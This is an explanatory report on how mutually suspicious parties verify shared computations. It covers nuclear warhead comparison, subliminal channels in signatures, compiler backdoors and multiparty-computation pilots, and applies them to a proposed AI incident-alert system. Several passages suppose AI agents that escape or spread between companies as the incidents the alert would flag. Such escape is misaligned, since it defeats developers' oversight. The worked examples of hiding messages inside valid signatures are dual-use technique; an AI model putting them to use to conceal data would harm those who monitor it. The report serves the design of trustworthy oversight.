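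Real counts vary by chance, by about the square root of the average. A genuine warhead would therefore give readings mostly between 90 and 110. This variation mustn't reveal anything either. If the host could load exactly 63 every time, only the other 37 would vary, and the readings would spread by about 6 instead of 10. After enough repetitions, the inspector could work out the 37 from the spread. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, avoid this by letting the preload vary by chance too. The sum of the two counts then has the same average and spread whatever the object is.

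A dishonest host could prepare preloads to suit the substitute. For example, preloads of 30, 48 and 55 would bring every reading in the table to 100. The inspector therefore also measures a trusted reference warhead, and decides at the last moment which set of preloads goes with which object. If one set suits the reference and the other suits the fake, he has an even chance of exposing the fraud by swapping them. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

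With more objects, the host's best plan is to replace all of them except the reference. If there are $n$ objects including the reference, and a mismatched object passes by luck with probability $\beta$, Philippe and colleagues calculate that the host escapes detection with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For ten objects and a $\beta$ of 0.1 this is 19 per cent, and further rounds reduce it.

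Philippe and colleagues built a small version. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so those from the measurement add to the preloaded ones without any electronics in the detector. Aluminium and steel cubes under a cover stood in for the warhead. Seven detectors were placed behind them, and each was expected to end up with a total of about 1,200 bubbles.

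Philippe and colleagues tested one genuine arrangement and four fakes. The genuine one gave readings consistent with chance. Three fakes, made by reversing the pattern or by adding or removing a steel cube, failed overwhelmingly. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would give readings at least as unusual as this fake's about 1.3 per cent of the time, so whether the fake fails depends on how strict a test the parties have agreed on. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter test or more repetitions for differences this small. They tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and used no nuclear material.

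The protection covers only honest hosts. When a fake warhead fails the test, the pattern of wrong readings shows how it differs from the real one. Philippe and colleagues regard this as a possible deterrent to cheating, but an honest host that loaded a detector wrongly would also reveal some information.

The inspectors also need a reference warhead that they trust and can keep trusting between inspections. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) thought the protocol made this harder, although they liked the idea of choosing the preloads and equipment at the last minute.

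### An Apple IIe and 500 components

Kütt and Glaser built their barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a large working copy. It is hard to hide anything in a processor this small, and implausible that anyone in the 1970s gave it a back door for defeating warhead inspections that nobody had yet designed.

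The computer records about 262,000 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes, and sorts them by energy into twelve groups. It then compares the number in each group, $M_i$, with the number in the template, $T_i$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{12} \frac{(M_i - T_i)^2}{T_i}$$

A group with 1,000 gamma rays in the template and 1,060 in the measurement adds 3.6 to the total. A small total means that the objects match. The parties would have to negotiate how large a total to accept, because genuine warheads differ slightly in age and manufacture.

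Kütt and Glaser tested the system with small laboratory sources, and it could detect subtle differences between them. But an old processor doesn't remove the need to check the software or the newly made cards that connect the computer to the detector. The computer also has to store a secret template.

Kowitt and colleagues went further and built a circuit without a processor. It has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or test one by one, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal from the detector. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within two short periods after each pulse from the source. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that would arrive in one period but few of those that would arrive in the other, so the ratio of the two counts indicates how much uranium-235 is present. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium used as a fake,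 a difference far too large to be chance.

This device shows the inspector two counts, which is more than a yes or a no. To hide their meaning, the host puts a uranium foil of secret thickness in the beam for both the reference and the inspected object. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) had developed this method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* and found that an inspector could work out at most the combined mass and composition of the object and the foil.

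Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still slip in a doctored component during manufacture or shipping. They haven't worked out a certification procedure, and their argument about simple parts doesn't cover the detector, the power supply or the cables.

### How far the comparison goes

In a warhead inspection, the parties try to answer one question about an object in the room. They know what plutonium is and can spend years negotiating what counts as a match. If the first measurement is unclear, they can turn the object round and measure it again.

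AI incidents are usually unforeseen. There is no template for the first agent that escapes in a new way, and no agreed list of attributes that would distinguish it from a harmless fault. Norway and the United Kingdom found that inspectors could confirm only what the host had declared. If the host hadn't declared a mass, for example, the barrier couldn't check for one. This limit matters for AI because the developers most need warnings about things nobody has thought to declare.

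The evidence is also weaker for incidents than for warheads, which makes the initialisation problem worse. D can type a false server address into its list in seconds, whereas faking the radiation from several kilograms of plutonium takes some effort. The event may also be over by the time anyone investigates, leaving only D's own logs to examine.

The comparison works much better for the threshold alert itself, which does depend on a fixed question, whether an indicator is on at least three of the five lists. Answering it may not require a modern processor. If each developer reduced its 500 entries to eight-byte codes, all five lists would take 20,000 bytes. At a hundred processor cycles for each of the 2.5 million comparisons, a chip like the 6502 would finish in about four minutes. The developers would still have to get their lists to the machine securely and guard it, but they could check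 the whole processor, which isn't possible with the chips that contain enclaves.

They should also expect the problem that the American experts had with their prototypes in 1999 and 2000. If no alert arrives for a month, they won't know whether there were no matches or the machine is broken. Three developers could test it by secretly agreeing on a dummy indicator and adding it to their lists. The dummy would be indistinguishable from a real entry, so a rigged machine would have to either raise the alert or reveal the rigging by failing to.

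## How could mutually suspicious governments check the same code and hardware?

A dummy indicator would expose a broken alert machine, but not one that raises the right alerts while copying the lists to somebody. To rule that out, both blocs have to examine the code and hardware themselves.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the US Sandia National Laboratories, worked on an earlier version of this problem. A treaty banning nuclear tests would have put one country's seismic sensors on another's territory. The host would control the ground around the sensors, so the monitoring country would need to know that the readings were real.

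### Readings that the host can read but can't forge

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a design in which engineers would fit seismometers into a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig the tube out would set off the seismometers.

The host could still interfere with the readings as they left the country. Encryption would prevent this, but then the host couldn't tell whether the sensor was sending anything besides earthquake data. Simmons wanted the host to be able to read every message but not forge any, which he called authentication without secrecy.

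*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key. The host has a different key that can only decrypt. It checks that the message contains only the reading and the zeros, then forwards it to the monitor. An encrypted message made up by the host would have a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something ending in 16 zeros.

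The designers assumed that both sides would lie. A country could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. Both sides therefore had to seal the sensor before it generated its own key, so that no official ever had a copy. The country that built the sensors might also hide extra functions in them, so it had to make several and let the other side take some apart.

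Simmons eventually claimed a complete technical solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. The solution links two or more authentication systems, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody can forge a reading without detection unless all the participants conspire. Simmons assumed that the sensor works and addressed only what people might do to the data afterwards.

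Public-key signatures are useful in treaties with many members, because any member can check a reading without being able to forge one. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended them partly for this reason. A later device called the Red Box, described in *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, signs data so that the host can black out sensitive parts and the monitor can still trust the rest. AI developers could use something similar to share incident logs without their customers' names.

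### Hidden messages in signatures

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a plan the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Trucks would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. A Soviet device in each silo would sign a one-bit message indicating whether the silo held a missile, and the Americans would pass the message on to Moscow. Ten more bits would be enough to identify the silo, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and the Soviet Union could then have aimed at the silos that held missiles.

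According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), experts had already approved the scheme when it reached Sandia, which was only supposed to help with the hardware. Simmons noticed that the signatures could carry the extra bits. The US National Security Agency accepted this in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the scheme, apparently because of its cost. ScienceBlogs also reports a reader's doubts about the treaty background, so some details may be wrong.

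The simplest hidden channel uses two secret keys instead of one. Messages encrypted with either key decrypt to the same reading under the host's key. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host sees the reading it expected, while the monitor encrypts that reading with both keys and checks which result matches the message. Twice as many encrypted messages now pass the test, so the host's chance of forging a message rises slightly, to one in 32,768.

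Digital signatures can hide much more, because many schemes use a new random number for every signature and only the signer knows whether it was really random. In ElGamal's scheme, everyone knows a prime $p$ and a number $w$, and the signer has a secret $u$. To sign a message $m$, the signer picks a random $r$, calculates $x = w^r$ modulo $p$, and finds the $y$ that satisfies

$$m = ux + ry \pmod{p-1}$$

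The signature is $x$ and $y$. A cheating signer uses the hidden message in place of $r$, and an accomplice who knows $u$ recovers it by solving the same equation for $r$.

Suppose $p$ is 23, $w$ is 5 and $u$ is 3, and the sensor wants to sign the reading 10 and hide the number 7 in the signature. It calculates $x = 5^7$, which is 17 modulo 23, then solves for $y$ and gets 13, since $3 \times 17 + 7 \times 13 = 142$, which is 10 modulo 22. The signature passes the host's checks. The accomplice solves $10 = 51 + 13r$ modulo 22 for $r$ and gets 7.

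Simmons pointed out in *A Secure Subliminal Channel* that an accomplice who knows $u$ can also forge signatures. That hardly matters if the sensor and the accomplice belong to the same country. Even without sharing $u$, a cheat can try random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature come out as desired. This takes about a thousand attempts, which is very little work for a modern chip.

Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA, so the signer can't hide data in the choice of number. That would have worked for the missiles, but the developers' alert has more places to hide data. Intel and AMD chips sign their attestation reports with a scheme that uses random numbers, so a doctored chip could hide a piece of A's list in a valid report. If A runs the Canadian matching protocol with a program that D's engineers wrote, the program could replace the random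 numbers in A's empty bins with A's own entries, encrypted so that only D can read them.

### Buying from a neutral country

The Moscow-Washington link of 1963 avoided most of these problems because it was simple. Both ends used commercial teleprinter cipher machines from Norway. Each machine combined messages with a tape of random characters, and the operators used each piece of tape only once. If the tape is truly random and stays secret, nobody can break such a cipher, however much computing power they have. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. Neither government had to reveal its own cipher designs or rely on the other's.

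Unfortunately, one-time tape only protects messages between people who are both supposed to read them. It can't compare five secret lists.

A supplier that seems neutral can secretly be controlled by a foreign government. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so they could read customers' messages. Germany sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its own until 2018. A customer who tested a weakened machine would have found that it encrypted and decrypted correctly, because the weakness was in the cipher itself.

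### From the specification to the compiler

An audit should therefore begin with the specification, which defines the cipher, the threshold, the limits on list length and the format of every message. Cryptographers from both blocs can study it, and so can anyone else if the blocs publish it. Any weakness in the specification will also be in every program that follows it correctly.

New methods are particularly risky. John Pollard broke one of the two signature schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of its presentation, and several related schemes were broken soon after publication. The blocs would be safer using ciphers that have survived many years of public attack. They have less choice for over-threshold matching, because the fast protocols are only a few years old.

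Next, mathematicians on each side can check the security proof line by line, with help from proof-checking software. If the proof contains a mistake, D could be able to read A's list while everyone believes this is impossible. A correct proof can still mislead if it assumes, for example, that no three participants will collude.

Programmers from both blocs then read the source code. One missing check could reveal entries below the threshold, and such a flaw is easy to pass off as an accident. Flaws are also harder to find in longer code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper not yet peer reviewed when it was released, notes that Linux has millions of lines and that people found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. The paper suggests a stripped-down operating system that does only what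 verification requires. Engineers could then try to prove mathematically that the code meets its specification, which is impractical for something as large as Linux.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and it can add a back door as it does so. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that did this to the program that checks passwords. It also detected when it was compiling its own source code and added the code for inserting back doors to each new copy of itself, so nobody could find the back door by reading the source of either program.

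David Wheeler worked out a test for hidden back doors in compilers. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no back door, the second compilation should produce an exact copy of it. Each bloc can supply its own unrelated compiler. The test could still miss a back door that both compilers share.

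### From the build to the update

Wheeler's test depends on reproducible builds, which also let each bloc confirm that the program on the machine came from the code it reviewed. Compilers often write the date, the folder name or the order of files into their output, so two builds of the same code can differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Engineers have to remove these differences and agree on the exact version of every tool before the blocs can compare hashes.

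Without this step, someone could publish clean code and distribute a different program. Something similar happened in 2024 to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Part of the back door was in the distributed package but not in the public code repository. A Microsoft engineer discovered it after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. If two blocs had both built from that package, their hashes would have matched even though both programs contained the back door, so blocs need to build from the files they have read.

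The keys and shares are made with a random number generator. Testing its output doesn't help much, because numbers that D can predict may look random to everyone else. In 2006 a programmer for Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code that had seemed to cause errors. For nearly two years, Debian systems could generate only about 32,000 different keys of each type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. Both blocs can inspect the generator's design, and each can contribute a secret random number to every shared key. If each side commits to its number before seeing the other's, the combination is unpredictable as long as one side is honest. For its own random numbers, A should use a generator built by its engineers.

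Checking a chip means comparing the finished product with its design, and then checking the design. Laboratories can remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, but a modern chip may have a hundred layers, and the process destroys it. Baker and colleagues suggest using many copies in parallel and examining only the parts that handle security. A back door in the chip could read everything the software is meant to hide. The back door may also be permanent, because the manufacturer burns some of the start-up code into the chip.

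At installation, engineers from both blocs would have to watch the machine as it moves from its crate to its locked room, load the program together and compare the hashes. Otherwise somebody might swap the approved machine for another, or attach one of the cheap devices that can read an enclave's memory.

Finally, anyone who can sign an update can replace the approved software with something else. The chip's designer can usually do this to the chip's lowest layers of software. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's signing keys if the other side doesn't trust the designer. The blocs could then have the machine accept only updates that both have signed.

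### Building twice, choosing at random and sealing together

The two blocs could each write their own program from the same specification. A would never have to run D's code, and both could give the programs the same test lists and investigate any difference in the results. This roughly doubles the programming work, and the specification has to settle every detail, down to how to write a server address. Different results during a real incident could also delay the alert while engineers look for the cause.

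Separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. Comparing answers also won't expose a program that leaks data in its random numbers but gets every answer right. To catch such a leak, the engineers would need to rerun a test with the same random numbers and compare every message.

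Dismantling a random sample of machines works best when there are many to choose from. Suppose D supplies 50 and has rigged five. Inspectors who take apart ten have about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one rigged machine. If D has rigged only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The inspection uses up ten machines and a good deal of laboratory time, and it doesn't protect the remaining machines from later tampering.

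Joint sealing helps detect later tampering. Each bloc puts its own seal on the case, so neither can open it without leaving evidence for the other. Both have to send people to inspect the seals and attend every repair. A can see from a broken seal that somebody has been inside, but by then D may have had A's list for a month. Seals also don't protect against a back door that was already there, or against signals that escape through the power supply.

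### Proposals for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues consider how states could verify rules about training and using large AI models, and propose six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work.

Each layer should be able to expose a violation if the others fail. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers could be circumvented until much more research is done, and they found that most of the specific problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but it is hard to say how well they would work. For incident sharing, people could supply evidence that D left an incident off its list, which a code audit will never provide.

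Baker and colleagues also argue that the checking hardware should be separate from the hardware it checks. Replacing four million AI chips with more secure ones, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. A separate device can be simple, and both sides can examine it. The developers' alert has an advantage here because it needs only one or two small machines.

Baker and colleagues suggest that, when sensitive data is being analysed, the verifying state supply and guard the computers while the inspected state controls the room around them. The inspected state would block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much data leaves. This arrangement suits cases where one side has the secrets and the other wants an honest answer. With the alert, both blocs want to protect secrets and get an honest answer, so they would need joint custody of the machine.

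*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation easier on verification methods and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluations. The protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who receives which details. Verification is relatively safe because it usually confirms a claim one side has already made.

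Verification also carries risks. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could put a back door into the verification system and use it to fake compliance. Inspectors who visit a data centre could also learn about its hardware and its vulnerabilities.

### What the auditors learn

If one of A's auditors finds a flaw in the alert program and reports it, both blocs can repair it. If she tells only her own government, that government may be able to read D's and E's lists. A flaw in a widely used component such as Linux would be even more valuable, because it might give access to thousands of other Chinese systems. The blocs could promise to report everything they find, but nobody can prove what an auditor noticed and kept to herself.

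Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing verification software in public and paying rewards for reported flaws. This makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because an outsider may find and report it. The rewards may need to be large. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws, and an intelligence agency might value such a flaw at much more.

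The blocs can also limit what an inspection reveals. If they write a short program solely for the alert, a flaw in it is of little use anywhere else. An old, simple processor reveals nothing about the chips in A's data centres. The auditors should examine machines bought for the purpose and never enter the developers' own buildings. These precautions would be difficult for the large-scale verification that Baker and colleagues have in mind, because inspectors would need to examine the data centre itself.

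### A patch in the middle of a crisis

Suppose a full review by both blocs takes six weeks. While a runaway agent is spreading between companies, a researcher discovers that a malformed entry makes the matching program reveal items below the threshold. A's engineers write a fix within three hours.

The developers could keep using the faulty program and risk their lists, or switch it off and lose the alert when they need it most. They could also install the repair before D and E have reviewed it, but that would give A a good opportunity to add a back door. A might even invent an emergency to create that opportunity.

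Even honest repairs can go wrong when rushed. In December 2021 the developers of Log4j, widely used logging software, found that their first repair for a severe flaw was incomplete and issued three more releases before the end of the month. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

Sending out a repair for review also reveals where the flaw is. Researchers showed in 2008 that software could compare a program with its repaired version and sometimes produce a working attack within minutes. If A sends its repair to D on Friday evening, D can use it to attack any machine still running the old version.

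Most solutions require work beforehand. The blocs could review a set of emergency settings, such as rejecting unusual entries, shortening the lists or turning off an optional feature. Engineers could then use these settings without adding new code. If each bloc has already written its own program, the developers could switch to the other program, provided the flaw isn't in the specification. A spare machine with a different processor would help if the flaw is in the chip.

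For anything else, the blocs would need reviewers on call and a strict limit on how many lines an emergency repair could change. A reproducible build would let both sides confirm quickly that the new program contains no other changes, but they would still have only hours to decide whether the changed lines were safe.

The blocs could let either side stop the machine but require both signatures to restart it with new software. This protects the lists, but it also lets D silence the alert by claiming to have found a flaw. While the machine is off, the developers could still pass a few urgent indicators over the governments' direct line, but the people at the other end could read them.

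## What have government programmes built, and what was used?

Governments have paid for research on secure computation since about 2010, and a few of the resulting systems have been used on real data. Most never became services that anyone relies on. The reasons matter to the five developers, because a system won't warn them of anything if people abandon it after a successful demonstration.

### Five American programmes

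Two US agencies paid for much of the work. DARPA funds research for the military, and IARPA does the same for the intelligence agencies.

| Programme | Agency | Began | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROCEED | DARPA | 2010 | Compute on encrypted data without decrypting it |
| SPAR | IARPA | 2011 | Search a database without revealing the query |
| Brandeis | DARPA | 2015 | Control what others can learn from shared data |
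| HECTOR | IARPA | 2017 | Let ordinary programmers write secure joint computations |
| SIEVE | DARPA | 2020 | Prove complicated claims in zero knowledge |

Neither agency runs services, so a programme can meet all its targets and still have no users when the money runs out.

SPAR was meant to let an analyst search another organisation's database without disclosing what she was looking for, and without seeing any records except those that matched. The programme's testers found that a search often took no more than about three times as long as in MySQL, an ordinary database. One design needed a second server whose operator wouldn't collude with the database's owner. The software took three years to build, and adding new kinds of query would probably have taken about as long again, because cryptographers had to redesign the protocol each time. HECTOR tried to solve this with programming languages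 and tools that would automate some of the cryptographers' work.

Brandeis included scenarios for military coalitions. In one, several countries send ships with aid to a country hit by a disaster. Planners need to know which ships can reach a suitable port in time, but the navies don't want to reveal where their ships are, and the host doesn't want to reveal what its ports can handle. The software would list the possible pairings of ships and ports for the planners to choose from. Coalition partners start with more trust in each other than A has in D, so this was an easier case than the developers'. No coalition has publicly said that it used the software on a real mission.

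### Proving that a flaw exists

Publishing a software flaw helps attackers, but telling only the software's maker may achieve nothing if the maker ignores the report. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020) set out a four-year plan, under SIEVE, to let someone who finds a flaw prove that it exists without showing it to anyone.

DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) describes the first results. One team took about eight minutes to convince another party that grit, a program that converts pictures for the Game Boy Advance, had a memory flaw. Another team worked on a small processor that controls household devices and produced proofs that a desktop computer could check in 23 to 256 seconds. This second team proved that it could open a smart lock without its key, and did so without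 revealing the method.

In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) then examined Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts connections to many websites. A visitor's computer can check that a server is still there by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request includes the message's length, which the faulty version of OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send five letters, claim to have sent 500, and receive the five letters followed by the next 495 characters in the server's memory, which might include somebody else's password.

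The proof works as follows:

1. Both sides translate the program's source code into instructions for a simple imaginary processor.
2. The prover runs the program on the secret input that triggers the flaw, and records every step.
3. Both sides build the same set of equations. The equations hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before and the program breaks an agreed safety rule along the way.
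4. The prover convinces the verifier, in zero knowledge, that the secret record satisfies the equations.

For OpenSSL, the safety rule was that a password received on one connection must never go out on another. Cuéllar and colleagues labelled each password with its connection and checked the labels on everything the server sent. Many security tools use labels like these to find possible leaks, but some of their warnings are false alarms. A proof can't have false alarms, so Cuéllar and colleagues designed their labelling method to miss some leaks but never detect one that isn't there.

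The verifier learns that some request, no longer than a stated length, makes OpenSSL leak a password within 1.3 million steps. It also learns a little about the types of instruction involved, but nothing that points directly to the message-checking feature. The proof took about 37 hours, and the two sides exchanged 460 gigabytes of data. All the flaws in these tests were already public and fixed, so nobody had to act on the result.

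D could use such a proof to warn A about a flaw in open-source software that both of them run. A would know that the warning was genuine and could take the software offline, without learning how to exploit the flaw. A couldn't repair the flaw until somebody supplied the details, though knowing that it existed would help A's engineers considerably in finding it.

This method suits other hazards less well. It requires code that both sides can see, so D couldn't use it for a flaw in its own private software. It also needs an exact safety rule, such as one against sending out another user's password. A rule against helping with a dangerous experiment isn't exact enough. The equations for a large AI model would also be enormous. Finally, the proof doesn't show that anyone has exploited the flaw, which is often what turns it into an incident.

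### Satellites on secret orbits

Satellite operators have a problem much like the developers'. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided, leaving more than 2,000 trackable fragments (Varkel, 2026, *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*). Precise orbital data would make collision warnings more accurate, but operators often keep it secret for commercial or military reasons, partly because it could help an enemy find a satellite's weak points.

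Most satellite operators already have a custodian for their orbital data. The Space Data Association, which the operators own, collects this data from its members and warns them when two satellites will pass too close. Its data centre had been running for a decade by the time it published *10 Years of Change in SSA* (2020). The US military also sends free warnings based on its own tracking.

Researchers have spent much of that time showing that MPC could do the same calculation without a custodian. PROCEED supported the early work, according to *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that makes an MPC system called Sharemind. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) used Sharemind to calculate the probability that two satellites would collide. Kamm and Willemson first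 had to build secure versions of ordinary operations such as square roots, because MPC protocols naturally handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers. RAND's *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing*, a 2014 study for the US Air Force, also examined the idea, and *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) developed it further.

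Cybernetica is now building a system called ShareSat with the European Space Agency (ESA). Two operators each split their satellite's predicted path into secret shares and send them to three servers. The operators have to trust the servers to follow the protocol and not to pool their shares. The servers find when the two satellites will be closest, then calculate the probability of a collision. They reveal only that probability, the time of closest approach and the names of the satellites.

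The paths consist of positions at one-minute intervals, so the servers have to estimate where each satellite is in between. Varkel tested this by removing a known position and estimating it from its neighbours. Drawing a straight line between the two nearest points gave an average error of 15 kilometres, because a satellite in low orbit falls that far below a straight line in a minute:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8.4 \times 60^2 \approx 15{,}000 \text{ metres}$$

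where 8.4 is the acceleration due to gravity at that height, in metres per second squared. Fitting a curve through six points reduced the error to 3 centimetres, well within ESA's limit of a metre. Each estimate then took about 16 milliseconds instead of 2.

The whole calculation takes about seven minutes for one pair of satellites, according to an internal Cybernetica report that Varkel cites. That is fast enough for a warning days ahead but far too slow to check every pair. The 17,610 satellites now in space make about 155 million pairs, which would take some 2,000 years to check one after another. ShareSat would therefore have to rely on ordinary tracking to pick out the suspicious pairs.

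Other researchers have tried homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. *Collision Risk Analysis for LEO Satellites with Confidential Orbital Data* (2025) identifies bootstrapping, one step of that method, as a major limit on its speed.

Brandon, Stillman and colleagues argue in *The Final Security Frontier* that the earlier designs hid too much. Ground stations can already measure a satellite's position, but outsiders can't measure the uncertainty in the satellite's own position estimate, which can reveal the quality of its sensors. They therefore kept only the uncertainty secret. On radiation-tolerant hardware, two satellites within 500 kilometres of each other could work out how to avoid a collision in 7.38 seconds, as long as both followed the protocol. ShareSat performed a different calculation, so the times aren't directly comparable.

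No operator appears to have replaced its custodian with MPC. Cybernetica (2025) was offering ShareSat to companies that make collision-avoidance software, and a year later Varkel was still improving its estimates of position. MPC can't help with dead satellites and debris, which have no operator to supply secret data.

Carnegie Endowment (2023) points out that operators accept different levels of risk and still need a way to coordinate their manoeuvres after a warning, or two satellites could move into each other's path. In September 2019 ESA moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a SpaceX satellite. The two organisations had exchanged emails when the risk was low, but SpaceX's staff missed the later messages about the increased risk because of a fault in their paging system. Both sides had the data they needed, so better cryptography wouldn't have prevented the breakdown in communication.

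### Tracing money between banks

The systems closest to daily use are those built to fight financial crime. Each country in the European Union has a financial intelligence unit, which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. The units share a network called FIU.net, and its matching tool, Ma3tch, lets one unit check whether another has the same person on file. *FinTracer and Friends* (2023) lists Ma3tch among the commercial-grade tools for this job.

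Ma3tch turns each unit's list of names into a coded filter. Other units can test names from their own lists against the filter but can't read the original list from it. However, they can test any other name they like, so the filter protects secrets less well than the keyed protocols that researchers have designed for matching cyber threats. This weakness is probably tolerable between agencies that are legally allowed to ask each other about suspects.

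A match only tells an analyst which unit to ask. The analyst then sends that unit an ordinary request, and its staff decide what they may release. There are no public figures on how often these requests lead to an investigation.

The network's main crisis came in December 2019, when the EU's data protection supervisor decided that Europol, the EU's police agency, had no legal right to run FIU.net because the files included people who were not formally suspected of a crime. The European Commission took over the network in 2021, and the units kept using it.

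Australia's financial intelligence unit, AUSTRAC, spent about four years gradually setting up a centre for privacy technology, according to Thomson Reuters' *Australia unveils world-first "privacy preserving" fintel encryption project*. The work became the Alerting Project, which Thomson Reuters reported was expanding with money from an A$28.4 million government grant. Criminals often move money through several banks so that no single bank sees the whole route. Banks can't simply share their suspicions, because telling another bank about a suspicious customer may be a crime.

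Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill describe a way round this in *FinTracer*. In their example, AUSTRAC wants to know whether money from disability payments is leaving the country through a chain of accounts. The banks give every account an encrypted number, which is 1 for accounts that received the payments and 0 for the rest. If account P at one bank has paid account Q at another, the banks add P's number to Q's. If Q has paid S at a third bank, they add Q's number to S's. The encryption lets the banks add the numbers without reading them.

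After an agreed number of steps, AUSTRAC decrypts the number attached to each account that sent large sums abroad. If the number for one such account, S, isn't 0, disability money may have passed through S. AUSTRAC learns about S but not about the innocent accounts, and S's bank learns that its customer needs a closer look.

Only AUSTRAC has the key, so it could also read any encrypted intermediate results that a bank secretly gave it. The banks therefore have to trust AUSTRAC and each other to keep to the protocol. The five developers would have to split the key between the blocs. Brand and colleagues, who all had posts at AUSTRAC, report that timings on a full-sized deployment prove the method can handle a whole country's accounts. The same team found the related task of recognising the same customer at different banks much harder. The encrypted method for this in *FinTracer and Friends*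 was probably too slow for lists of 20 million people.

It isn't clear whether AUSTRAC still uses FinTracer. The agency's best-documented recent success came from conventional data pooling. Its *2024–25 Fintel Alliance Annual Report Extract* (2025) describes how it ordered banks to hand over records of cash deposits. Analysts from AUSTRAC and the banks designed dashboards for the combined data and found criminal networks that police are now pursuing. AUSTRAC then made this "Collaborative Analytics Hub" permanent.

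iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub* reports that AUSTRAC now wants to replace the hub with a larger platform that would exchange information almost in real time. A spokesperson wouldn't say what technology the hub uses, so some of the encryption work may survive inside it.

### Adding up cyber losses

Companies could better judge which security measures are worth paying for if they could learn from attacks on other companies. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Cooperative Cyber Risk Assessment*, by Hogan, Luther and colleagues, proposed using MPC to share this experience, because companies don't like to admit to attacks. MIT's SCRAM platform later tried this with real companies.

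In a pilot that MIT researchers published in 2020, six large companies submitted encrypted answers about 171 security measures and their losses from 49 incidents. The companies could decrypt the totals only by working together, so no company could read another's answers. Each company could compare itself with the group and decide where to spend its security budget.

SCRAM is encouraging evidence that companies will contribute embarrassing data if nobody else can see it. It is less useful as evidence about urgent alerts, because companies can study a table of average losses at any time. The companies also had little reason to lie, since a false entry would have distorted a comparison they wanted.

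### Why so few trials became services

The need for specialists is a larger obstacle than computing time. A seven-minute computation is acceptable for a satellite warning, and a 37-hour one is a serious obstacle only if the flaw is urgent. But specialists have to design the protocol and then change it whenever users want a different answer, whereas an ordinary custodian can often answer a new question the same afternoon.

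The legal ban on discussing suspicious customers gave Australian banks a reason to try encryption, but the law also gave AUSTRAC the power to demand their data. Once it used that power, it could analyse the records without any special protocol. Neither the United States nor China could do the same, because neither can send a legal notice to the other's developers.

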